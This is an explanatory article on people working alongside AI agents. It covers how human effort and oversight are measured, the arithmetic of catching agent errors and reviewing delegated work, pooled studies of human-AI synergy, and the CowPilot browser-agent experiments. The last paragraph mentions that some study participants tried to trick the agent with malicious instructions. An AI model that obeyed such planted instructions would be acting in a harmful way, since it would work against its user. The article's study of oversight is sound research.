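# Human-in-the-loop collaboration with AI agents: how much human effort is needed and what the pairing buys

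## What a human in the loop does, and how the effort is counted

In human-in-the-loop collaboration, a person and an AI agent work on the same task, and the person can direct, check or correct what the agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, a system that reads a recipe, opens a supermarket's website and fills a basket is an agent, but a chatbot that only writes out the recipe is not. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the state of the screen or the files, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The person may contribute a great deal or almost nothing. The practical question is how much effort the person's contribution takes and what benefit it brings, since the agent could often have carried on alone and the person could often have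 done the job without it.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Neither definition includes a role for the person once the work has started, and users can be unsure what their role is. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to issue a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

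Suppose someone tells an agent to order a water filter that fits their refrigerator, costs under $40 and arrives by Friday. The agent opens a shop's website, types the model number into the search box, sorts the results and clicks on one. Each action, such as a click, an edit or a command, is a step, and the full sequence of steps by both agent and person is the trajectory. In fully autonomous mode, the agent goes from the instruction to the finished order with no human action in between. In copilot mode the agent still acts by default, but the person may pause it, correct it or take over at any step.

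### Where a person can act

The human first writes the instruction, and people tend to leave things out of it. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked participants why they had interrupted a web agent. Some replied that they had left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste, and noticed only when they saw the agent choosing against it. Reviewing a plan gives the user a second chance to catch such problems before the work starts. In one mode described in Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the user approves a plan and the agent then acts alone within it, checking again before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. Removing a bad step at this stage takes little effort. But a plan covers only what the agent could foresee, so it can miss details that emerge later, such as a shop stocking two filters with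 nearly identical part numbers.

Once the work is under way, the person can approve actions, answer questions, interrupt or take over. The effort this takes depends mostly on who starts the exchange. In agent-initiated help, the agent stops and asks for information, a choice or approval, so the person doesn't have to watch it in the meantime. In a human-initiated takeover, the person steps in unasked, which requires someone to be watching. Products mix the two in different proportions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a cautious manual mode, in which the agent pauses before each action until the user allows or denies it. The opposite setting, auto-approve, lets the agent act without asking each time. Operator, a browser agent from 2025, fell between these settings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it asked the user to take over for passwords and card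 numbers, and to approve an order before it was submitted.

An intervention is an unbroken stretch in which the person has control, and it may last several steps. A handback is the return of control to the agent afterwards.

After the agent finishes, the human reviews the work and repairs any mistakes. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to check the result and its source before relying on it. The value of a late check depends on how easily the mistake can be reversed. A user can remove the wrong filter from a shopping basket with a click, but may have to go to the post office to return it after delivery. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly divides the oversight of AI in general into design time, run time and inspection time, and concentrates on run time because laws increasingly require oversight at that stage.

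How many of these openings the person gets is up to the designer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles, in order of shrinking involvement:

- An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the doing, and can take control at any time.
- A consultant gives preferences and feedback to an agent that leads. This person can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way of taking the controls.
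- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues take the same imaginary agent through all five roles, keeping the model, tools and request the same, to illustrate that autonomy is separate from capability. A very able agent can still have to ask before every click. Their use of "copilot" may confuse readers because they apply it to the operator's role, where the person leads. In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) use the word for an agent that leads while the person may interrupt, which is the sense defined above.

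Much of this thinking predates language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. At one end the human does everything; at the other the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. The middle levels include a computer that acts only on approval and one that acts unless the person stops it in time. Researchers still use the scale: *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) compares its own five levels with it. However, a fixed level does not determine when a system should interrupt the user during a job. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated that as a problem of expected value. His test system, LookOut, examined each email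 as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, including bothering the user needlessly. Horvitz's twelve principles include giving the user an easy way to start or stop the service by hand, and preferring to do less, but correctly, when the user's goal is unclear.

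### Counting the effort

Back to the refrigerator. In this invented session the person sits at the screen from start to finish.

| What happens | Steps | Person acting (seconds) | Person watching or reading (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes the instruction | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent opens the shop, searches, sorts, opens the wrong filter | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Person pauses the agent, goes back, opens the right filter | 2 | 12 | 0 |
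| Agent picks delivery, fills the basket, opens the checkout, enters the address | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Person types the card details at the agent's request | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Person reads the order summary and approves it | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent places the order | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Person reads the confirmation | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 50 | 110 |

The person took 3 of the 12 steps, so the human step share (the person's steps divided by all steps in the trajectory) is 25%. The person intervened twice, once in a two-step takeover that they started and once for a single step that the agent requested. Both interventions ended in a handback. Active time was 50 seconds. Monitoring time, which the person spends watching or reading the agent's work without acting, was 110 seconds.

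Suppose that the same person, shopping alone, would have needed ten steps of 12 seconds each, or two minutes. The session with the agent took 160 seconds of that person's time, a third more than doing the whole job by hand, even though the person did only a quarter of the steps. Counting only steps would therefore make the agent seem to save effort.

Monitoring takes up most of the person's time in the watched session, but it is also how they caught the mistake. If the person instead writes the instruction, leaves, and returns only to enter the card, approve the summary and read the confirmation, they spend 58 seconds, less than half the time of shopping alone. But nobody is watching when the agent opens the wrong filter, so catching the mistake depends on whether the person spots a wrong part number during ten seconds with the order summary.

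Logs of real sessions seldom show how much time people spend watching the agent. Guo and colleagues recorded both steps and seconds for 20 people sharing web tasks with an agent. On the ten tasks given to everyone, the average session had 8.7 steps, 1.6 of them human, and lasted 117 seconds, of which human actions took 23.9. The other 93.1 seconds count as the agent's time, whether or not the person was watching. The person's actual time on an average session could therefore be anywhere from 24 to 117 seconds, a nearly fivefold range.

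Step shares also need care, because authors use different denominators. If a person takes three steps and the agent takes nine, the human share is 25% of all steps, or 33% when divided by the agent's steps alone. Guo and colleagues call both measures "intervention intensity". Their formula divides by the agent's steps, but the caption of their results table describes a percentage of all actions. Neither version includes the instruction or the approval, which took the person in the example 32 seconds and added no steps to the trajectory.

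A count of interventions also hides how much mental effort each one takes. Typing a card number counts as one intervention, and so does working out whether a cheaper filter would void the refrigerator's warranty. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by the mental effort they demand. At the lowest level, the person mostly monitors and decides only when to let the AI resume. Rethinking the goal takes far more effort.

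Monitoring takes skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as a signal detection task, in which the observer has to pick out the few events that matter from many that do not, and can fail by missing a real problem or raising a false alarm. Observers perform worse when an interface hides the relevant cues, delays them or scatters them over several systems, so the same amount of monitoring time gives more protection with some designs than with others.

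The length of a session measures how much of a person's time it took, but is a poor guide to how much oversight the agent received, which may be none. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described staying active in a session with an AI without necessarily reasoning about its content. Some did this deliberately, on tasks they thought didn't deserve more effort, but others did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. One realized it only after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

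Feng and colleagues propose looking instead for the least human involvement an agent needs to succeed. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success threshold, a standby user adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. A result such as "this agent needs an approver" would be more useful to a buyer than a success rate alone. The method is also expensive, since an agent that needs a lot of help must go through up to five rounds.

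### Better than what?

A success rate for the pair means little without a baseline, and a study can choose among three. Comparing the pair with the agent alone shows what the person adds, while a gain over the person alone shows what the agent adds and is called augmentation. The strictest baseline is whichever partner does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call a gain over that baseline synergy.

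The three comparisons can give very different results on the same data. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an older experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction before making their own choice. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and the other was to classify pictures of birds. Neither AI was an agent, but the comparisons are calculated the same way. The web tasks come from Ou and colleagues, who tested 27 of them in January 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was weak even then.

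| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair | Gain over AI | Gain over person | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 | +9 | +9 |
| Web tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 89% | 81% | +77 | −8 | −8 |

Only the bird task shows synergy. The hotel reviews show augmentation without synergy, because people did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still. On the web tasks, adding a person to the agent raised success by 77 percentage points, but the person alone did 8 points better than the pair. The pair's gain over the agent equals its gain over the person (here, minus 8 points) plus the gap between the person and the agent (85 points). A weak enough agent guarantees a large gain on this measure, because a person who ignored the agent and did all the work would produce one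 too.

The agent's solo score can also be low for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic's guide lists purchases among the actions that Claude may not take in the browser. An agent under this rule will always fail to buy the filter on its own, so any customer who can complete the purchase will improve the result.

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where either partner could work alone, a pair that does worse than the better one needs some other justification, such as speed or lower risk. Each outcome also needs its own comparison, because a pair can be more accurate but slower. In the watched filter order, the pair got the right part, as the person would have alone, but it took forty more seconds of the person's time.

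## When a pair should beat either partner: the arithmetic and the pooled experiments

An agent is more likely to fail at a long task because one wrong step can spoil the result. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. The agent alone then completes the task correctly with probability pⁿ. If it gets 90% of its steps right, it completes a seven-step task only 48% of the time.

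Now put a person beside it who catches and fixes a share c of the errors. A step comes out right if the agent gets it right, or if the agent gets it wrong and the person repairs it. Its chance of success rises to p + (1 − p)c, and the whole task succeeds with probability (p + (1 − p)c)ⁿ. With c = 0.927, each step succeeds 99.27% of the time and the task 95% of the time. The person makes n(1 − p)c corrections, or about 0.65 per task. Two corrections for every three tasks are enough to double the success rate. (These rates lie close to those in the CowPilot study, but the inputs illustrate the formula and do not come from a fit to that study's data.)

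This is the most favourable case for copilot mode. It hides some of the person's work, because they have to look at all seven steps to find the 0.7 that are wrong on average. It also assumes that errors are independent, that every fix is sound, and that the person's attention never drops. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time, and then lengthening the task, changes the result as follows.

| Change to the example | Agent alone | With the person |
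|---|---|---|
| No change | 48% | 95% |
| Half the tasks are easy (p = 1), half hard (p = 0.8) | 60% | 95% |
| One fix in ten fails | 48% | 89% |
| Person spoils 1% of the agent's correct steps | 48% | 89% |
| Person catches only half the errors after the third step | 48% | 80% |
| Task has 70 steps instead of seven | 0.06% | 60% |

When errors cluster in hard tasks, the pair does about as well as before, but the agent alone does better than the formula predicts, so the person adds less. Dependence is worse when both partners tend to make the same mistakes. Two part numbers that look alike to the agent may look alike to the person too, and then c is lowest where the agent most needs help. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) argues more formally for a similar condition, that the pair outperforms both partners only if each can correct the other's mistakes, which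 requires that their errors not coincide. In the seven clinical datasets the paper examined, combining the two did not guarantee synergy.

In the fourth row of the table, the person wrongly overrides a share b of the agent's correct steps. Each step then succeeds with probability p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c, and the person does net harm once pb exceeds (1 − p)c. With the 90% agent, that happens when the person spoils more than 10% of its correct steps. With an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, and the same c, the limit falls to just under 1%, because there are fewer wrong steps to fix and more correct ones to spoil.

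Attention matters more as tasks get longer. Keeping a 70-step task at 95% would require the person to catch 99.3% of errors instead of 92.7%, while making about seven corrections. Attention tends to fall over that much monitoring. Some errors, such as an email already sent, cannot be fixed by the time anyone sees them, so they count as misses however alert the person is.

### When handing over the whole task saves time

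A person can also delegate the whole task, do something else, and review the result. Let T be the time the job takes by hand, r the time spent instructing the agent and reviewing its work, and p now the chance that the whole task succeeds. The person always spends r, and with probability 1 − p must also do the job by hand, so delegating takes r + (1 − p)T of their time on average. That is less than T when r < pT. For a one-hour task and an agent that succeeds half the time, instructing and reviewing must together take less than 30 minutes. If they take 20 minutes, delegating takes 50 minutes on average and saves 10. The rule is slightly too strict because it treats a failed attempt as worthless, when the person may be able to salvage part of it.

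Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied this logic to OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. In their scenario, an expert tries the model, reviews the output, tries again if it is not good enough, and does the work by hand if the model keeps failing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reports that they calculated a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, a 2025 model. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark said "roughly 100x faster", which leaves out the expert's review and rework. Lijo also calculates that review time would cap GPT-5's speedup at 3.6 times even if every output were perfect. That cap implies that review took about 28% as long as doing the work by hand, so by the rule above a single attempt saves time only if more than 28% of outputs pass.

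Newer models pass more often, which raises p, but they do not make reviewers read faster. The benchmark also supplies the full context of each task in the prompt. In an office, somebody has to assemble that context, and the time this takes counts toward r.

Now suppose the reviewer misses one in ten failures instead of catching them all. The average time for the one-hour task falls from 50 minutes to 47, because the person skips some rework that they should have done, but 5% of the tasks now go out with a defect. Delegation then saves 13 minutes per task, which is worthwhile only if a defect takes less than 260 minutes to deal with later (13 ÷ 0.05). If it takes ten hours, delegation loses 17 minutes per task. Lijo calls the 260-minute figure the break-even defect cost. Readers can compare it with the time a defect would take in their own work, without accepting anyone else's estimate.

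Lijo treats review as a search with diminishing returns, in which the chance that a defect stays hidden shrinks exponentially with the minutes spent looking. Suppose that finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than 0.85% of drafts are defective (5 ÷ (600 − 10)), and the best length of review is 5 × ln(q ÷ 0.0085) minutes, where q is the share of defective drafts. That gives 12 minutes at q = 10% and less than one minute at 1%, but 0.85% of the work goes out with a defect in both cases. A better agent therefore shortens the review without reducing the share of defective work that goes out, until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts are defective and checking no longer saves time.

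Someone who thinks the agent errs ten times less often than it does will check too little. In the same example, with an agent that errs on more than 8.5% of drafts, this person appears to save a further 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed defects are counted. Someone who thinks the agent errs ten times more often than it does loses only about seven minutes. The exact amounts depend on the assumed search curve, but whatever the curve, over-trust never slows the work or improves its quality.

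Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. However, the reviewer checked either nearly all the figures or nearly none, instead of following the model's smooth curve. The test included no human reviewers.

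*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate and how carefully to check, trading the chance of success against effort. Quality can fall in that model even though the worker behaves rationally, since checking takes the worker's own time while a missed defect often harms someone else.

### How many agents one person can run

If the agent works unattended for long enough, the person can use the time to run another. Olsen and Goodrich gave a formula for this in their 2003 paper on robots, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. The number of robots one operator can handle, which they called fan-out, is the time a robot works acceptably without attention divided by the time the operator then spends on it, plus one. An agent that runs for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention takes up a tenth of the person's time, so one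 person can run at most ten.

The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that no two agents need the person at once. Suppose instead that agents stop at random, each running for an average of 45 minutes and then needing an average of five minutes of attention, and that both times vary widely (exponentially, as in the standard queueing model). With ten agents, the person is then busy 83% of the time, and an average of 1.7 agents are waiting for attention.

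The five minutes will not stay constant, either. Olsen and Goodrich split the operator's effort into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that plan as a command. Choosing gets harder as the number of robots grows, and they thought that picking up the context after each switch was probably the largest limit on fan-out, regardless of the robots' abilities. Some jobs also limit how many robots are useful. For example, a third robot doesn't help when there are only two targets. Most of the operator's effort is thinking, which is hard to time directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used the equation to calculate effort from measurements of fan-out and the robots' activity time.

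In software, the 45 minutes should end when the quality of the work drops below an acceptable level, which may be well before the agent stops and asks. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves toward its target at full speed but is heading into a dead end. A coding agent that has misread its instructions can likewise look productive for a long time.

### When a question is worth the interruption

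Asking for help early would prevent many such detours, but each question uses some of the attention that fan-out depends on. In the water filter example, the agent might be 80% sure which of two nearly identical filters is right. If it chooses wrong, the person spends 30 minutes returning the parcel. Answering a question takes them two minutes, including the time to get back to what they were doing. Guessing would therefore take an average of six minutes of the person's time (20% of 30), so the agent should ask. If it is 95% sure, the average falls to 1.5 minutes and it should go ahead. The two options break even at about 93%.

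Horvitz made the same kind of calculation for LookOut, the email assistant. The system assigns a value to each combination of what it does and what the user wants, then weights these values by the probability that the user wants the service. It does nothing below one probability threshold, acts above a higher one, and asks in between. Both thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should require a higher probability before acting. When the user is rushed, failing to help does more harm, so a lower probability is enough. The time lost to a question also varies. If a question breaks the shopper's concentration and takes eight minutes instead of two, the agent should guess whenever its guess is more than 73% likely to be right.

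*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. Its agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For every candidate question, it simulates the likely answers, revises the probabilities after each one, and works out how good its best action would then be. The value of the question is the average improvement over acting immediately, and the agent asks only if this exceeds the burden on the user. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping.

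The method failed when each question carried a large penalty. In a mixed guessing and diagnosis game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. One possible reason is that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for guessing animals. Dong and colleagues set the penalty themselves and kept it the same for every question, so the tests show that an agent can respond to a stated penalty, but they don't measure how much a question burdens a real person. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) begins to measure this by giving agents a budget of interruptions and having people judge how burdensome the exchanges are, since one question can be more tiresome than another of the same length.

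The value of human input also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. On a set of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% when they learned it 10% of the way through, but only to 50% when they learned it at 30%, and learning it after 70% made no difference. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, kept some of their value until about halfway. Some of these groups had as few as five combinations of task and model. When the models (from late 2025) had to decide for themselves when to ask, they did not ask at the right time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in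 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

When several agents share one person, each question also delays the other agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for a missing detail, ask the person, or work on other parts of the job. The model assigns separate costs to searching, notifying the person, answering and waiting. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. No scheme that scores each agent's question on its own can be optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others in the queue. The paper's method therefore estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with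 common rules. It assumes that the person always answers correctly.

### One ratio for the whole task

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, tries to combine these pieces into a single number. A task's leverage is the human work that the agent displaces, divided by the human time spent planning, resolving interruptions and reviewing. If an agent takes over a one-hour job, and a person spends ten minutes planning it, four answering the agent's questions and ten reviewing the result, the leverage is 2.5.

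The framework adds a conservation rule that every task requires a certain amount of information from the person, who chooses only when to supply it. If they leave something out of the plan, they have to supply it later by answering a question or correcting the work during review. As the agent accumulates memory of earlier work, questions and review could in principle disappear, but planning cannot, because each task contains something new that memory can't supply. This limits the leverage on a single task. Leverage on a recurring task can exceed that limit because the person plans once and the agent runs many times.

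Little of this has evidence behind it yet. Loosmore lists ten open problems, including how fast shared memory speeds up communication, how to measure a task's novelty, and how much effort a unit of information takes in each phase. It is plausible that information takes more effort to use when it arrives late, and the timing results of Gulati and colleagues support this for goals. They also suggest that the conservation rule is too simple, because a goal supplied at 70% of the run was useless rather than just harder to use.

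The leverage ratio assumes that the task succeeds and leaves out time spent watching the agent run. In the earlier example with T = 60, r = 20 and p = 0.5, leverage is 3, but once the person redoes failed attempts by hand, they get only 1.2 hours' worth of work per hour spent. In the watched filter order from the previous section, instructing, intervening and reviewing took 70 seconds, and the job would have taken 120 seconds by hand, for a leverage of 1.7. Including the 90 seconds of watching lowers it to 0.75, meaning that using the agent took longer than doing the job by hand would have.

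### What the pooled experiments found

This arithmetic depends on quantities that have to be measured, above all how many errors people fix and how many good answers they spoil. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure the net effect. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and followed the citations of those they accepted. Each experiment had to measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these provided 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

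On average, the pair did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so synergy was not the norm. Augmentation was common, and the pair did better on average than the person alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working unaided.

The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. The pair beat both partners when the person outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The formula with spoiled answers shows how much this judgment can matter. In the hotel-review and bird experiments described earlier, the AI was right 73% of the time. A person who fixes 40% of its errors but overturns 20% of its correct answers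 brings the total down to 69%, the score for hotel reviews. Fixing 75% and overturning 4% gives the 90% seen with birds. Other combinations would produce the same totals, but the hotel score could fall below 73% only if people overruled the AI on some answers it had right.

Results also varied by type of task. Decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, showed a loss (g = −0.27), while creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain (g = 0.19). The difference was statistically significant, but the interval for creation tasks, based on only 34 effect sizes, included zero (−0.09 to 0.48). One explanation is that creative work splits more naturally into parts, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final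 choice.

This last point limits how far the study applies to agents. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a human made the final choice. People did not delegate a sequence of steps and had to consider every case, so they saved no effort that could offset a loss of accuracy. The AI systems also dated from 2020 to 2023 and were mostly not generative. Results varied so much between experiments (differences beyond sampling noise accounted for 97.7% of the variation) that the average is a poor forecast for any single system. The warning that adding a person to a stronger AI can make the result worse still applies to agents.

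A 2025 reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues for less pessimism. It re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that most never told participants whether their answers had been right, which gave them little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Synergy was somewhat higher in studies that gave this feedback. It was positive in studies that combined feedback with explanations from the AI, and negative in those that gave explanations without feedback. The studies also differ in other ways, and the re-analysis calls the overall effect of feedback tentative. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic, since knowing when the AI is wrong raises c and lowers b.

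Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the pooled analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Pairs again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better partner (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Only 171 of the effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person added anything to what the AI could do alone.

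One of the more hopeful findings from 2024, that pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, looks weaker in the new data. Pairs beat people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was. The data extraction appears sound so far, since a second agent, built on a different company's model, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers. However, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the AI in these experiments is older than the date of the analysis suggests.

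In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Their 2024 analysis had included only three such experiments, too few to tell. Working with an agent is more like dividing a task than taking advice, which is some reason to expect better results from it. But the finding is a correlation across experiments, one of many they tested without correcting for multiple comparisons, and tasks that divide neatly may simply be easier to share.

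## CowPilot and its successors: people and agents sharing a web browser

In most of the pooled experiments, people accepted or rejected an AI's advice. In CowPilot, a Chrome extension, a person and an agent take turns working on the same task, and the software logs the steps of both. Huq and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released it in January 2025 and presented it at a computational linguistics conference that April. In their test with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the pair completed 95% of the tasks while the person took only 15.2% of the steps. Neither number includes the time the person spent watching, and the agent was much weaker than current ones.

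### How control changes hands

The user types a goal and the agent starts work. Before each action, CowPilot highlights the button or text box the agent is about to use and shows the agent's reason. The action goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds, so the user can stop a mistake without approving every step.

When the user rejects an action or pauses the agent, they can use the page normally while the extension records what they do. Browsers record typing a single word as several small events, mixed with irrelevant mouse movements. GPT-4o therefore translates the log into the kinds of action the agent can take, such as clicking an element, typing text, scrolling or opening an address. It merges keystrokes in the same box into one typing action, drops repeats and adds a short description of each action. As a result, a typed sentence counts as one human step, however many keys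 the user pressed.

CowPilot adds the user's translated actions to the agent's action history. When the user presses resume, the agent reads the combined history and the current page, then chooses its next action. Without the user's actions in the history, it might repeat the step the user just corrected. The user can take over and hand back control as often as they like. At the end, the agent marks the task as finished or failed, and the user can overrule that verdict.

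Huq and colleagues illustrate the process with an example from a discussion site. The agent had to find whoever wrote the latest post in the "space" forum and count how many of that person's comments had more downvotes than upvotes. It opened the list of forums, could not find the right one and kept scrolling. The user opened the space forum and pressed resume. The agent then found the latest post and went on to the comments.

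Users often stepped in when the agent was stuck like this, or when it did something plainly wrong, such as clicking "Customers" while looking for an order. A person can spot either problem within the five-second window. Choosing between two nearly identical part numbers, as in the water filter example, would take longer, so the user would have to pause the agent to check.

### The test on 27 tasks

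Huq and colleagues picked 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own copies of websites for agents to use. The tasks covered five sites and three levels of difficulty, and three of the authors acted as the users. The team tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, each in fully autonomous mode and in copilot mode, and added a baseline in which people worked without an agent.

| Setup | Success | Agent steps | Human steps | Interventions | Successes in which the agent took the last step |
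|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Person with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5% |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | n/a | n/a |

(Steps and interventions are averages per task. The last column is a percentage of all tasks.)

With GPT-4o, users took 1.14 of the 7.50 steps in an average trajectory, compared with 9.93 steps when they worked alone. With Llama, the weaker model, they took 4.15 of 8.92 steps, and a typical intervention lasted 3.6 steps, up from 1.6 with GPT-4o. Users working with Llama still took fewer than half as many steps as they did alone, but they also completed fewer tasks.

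The last column, which Huq and colleagues call "agent-driven completion", gives the share of tasks that end successfully with the agent taking the final step, as an earlier draft of their paper states more clearly. They conclude that the agent drove up to half of the successes "on its own", but the measure doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. The person may have supplied the decisive step before the agent finished the task, as in the forum example, or the agent may have done nearly everything before the person finished it with one click.

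The same column suggests that handbacks were less common than the forum example implies. The pair succeeded on 95% of tasks and the agent finished 52%, so the person finished the other 43%. If each of the person's finishes began with an intervention, at least 0.43 of the 0.73 interventions per task, or nearly six in ten, never led to a handback.

### Testing the headline

All three users probably ran every one of the 27 tasks, for a total of 81 runs. A success rate of 95% fits 77 successes in 81 runs but no whole number out of 27, since 25 would be 93% and 26 would be 96%. Assuming 81 runs, the standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/81 + p₂(1 − p₂)/81], and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

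| Comparison | Successes out of 81 | Difference (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with GPT-4o against GPT-4o alone | 77 and 39 | +46.9 | 6.1 | +35.1 to +58.8 |
| Person with GPT-4o against person alone | 77 and 72 | +6.2 | 4.2 | −2.1 to +14.5 |
| Person with Llama 8B against person alone | 66 and 72 | −7.4 | 5.6 | −18.3 to +3.5 |

The pair's lead over GPT-4o is far too large to be noise, but its lead over the person could be noise, so the test gives only weak evidence of synergy. The shortfall with Llama is also within the noise. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because three runs of the same task are not independent. Even if the three runs counted as one, the lead over GPT-4o alone would be at least 26 points.

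More runs would not fix the study's other problems. The users had built the tool, so they knew how it worked and had a reason to pay attention. They also did the same tasks in different modes, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have biased the comparison. Someone who has watched GPT-4o fail at a task knows where to expect trouble the second time. The agent judged whether a task had succeeded unless the user overruled it, so the same three people had the final say.

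The step counts also leave out monitoring time, and CowPilot requires someone to watch throughout. The agent took 6.36 steps per task, and the user had up to five seconds to object to each, so the waiting alone could take 32 seconds. The user was spared 8.79 steps. If those steps would have taken less than 3.6 seconds each, the user could have finished sooner by hand, even with a model that responded instantly. GPT-4o's response time added to the wait, but the test results don't include times, so the total can't be calculated.

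### CowCorpus: 20 people and 400 sessions

Huq and colleagues expected the results to vary with the user and planned a larger study. In February 2026, a team including CowPilot co-author Zora Zhiruo Wang released CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 trajectories recorded with CowPilot and GPT-4o. Each of 20 participants did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing. The tasks they chose included looking up facts, shopping, drafting emails and passing work between the agent and ChatGPT. Some participants tried to trick the agent with malicious instructions.

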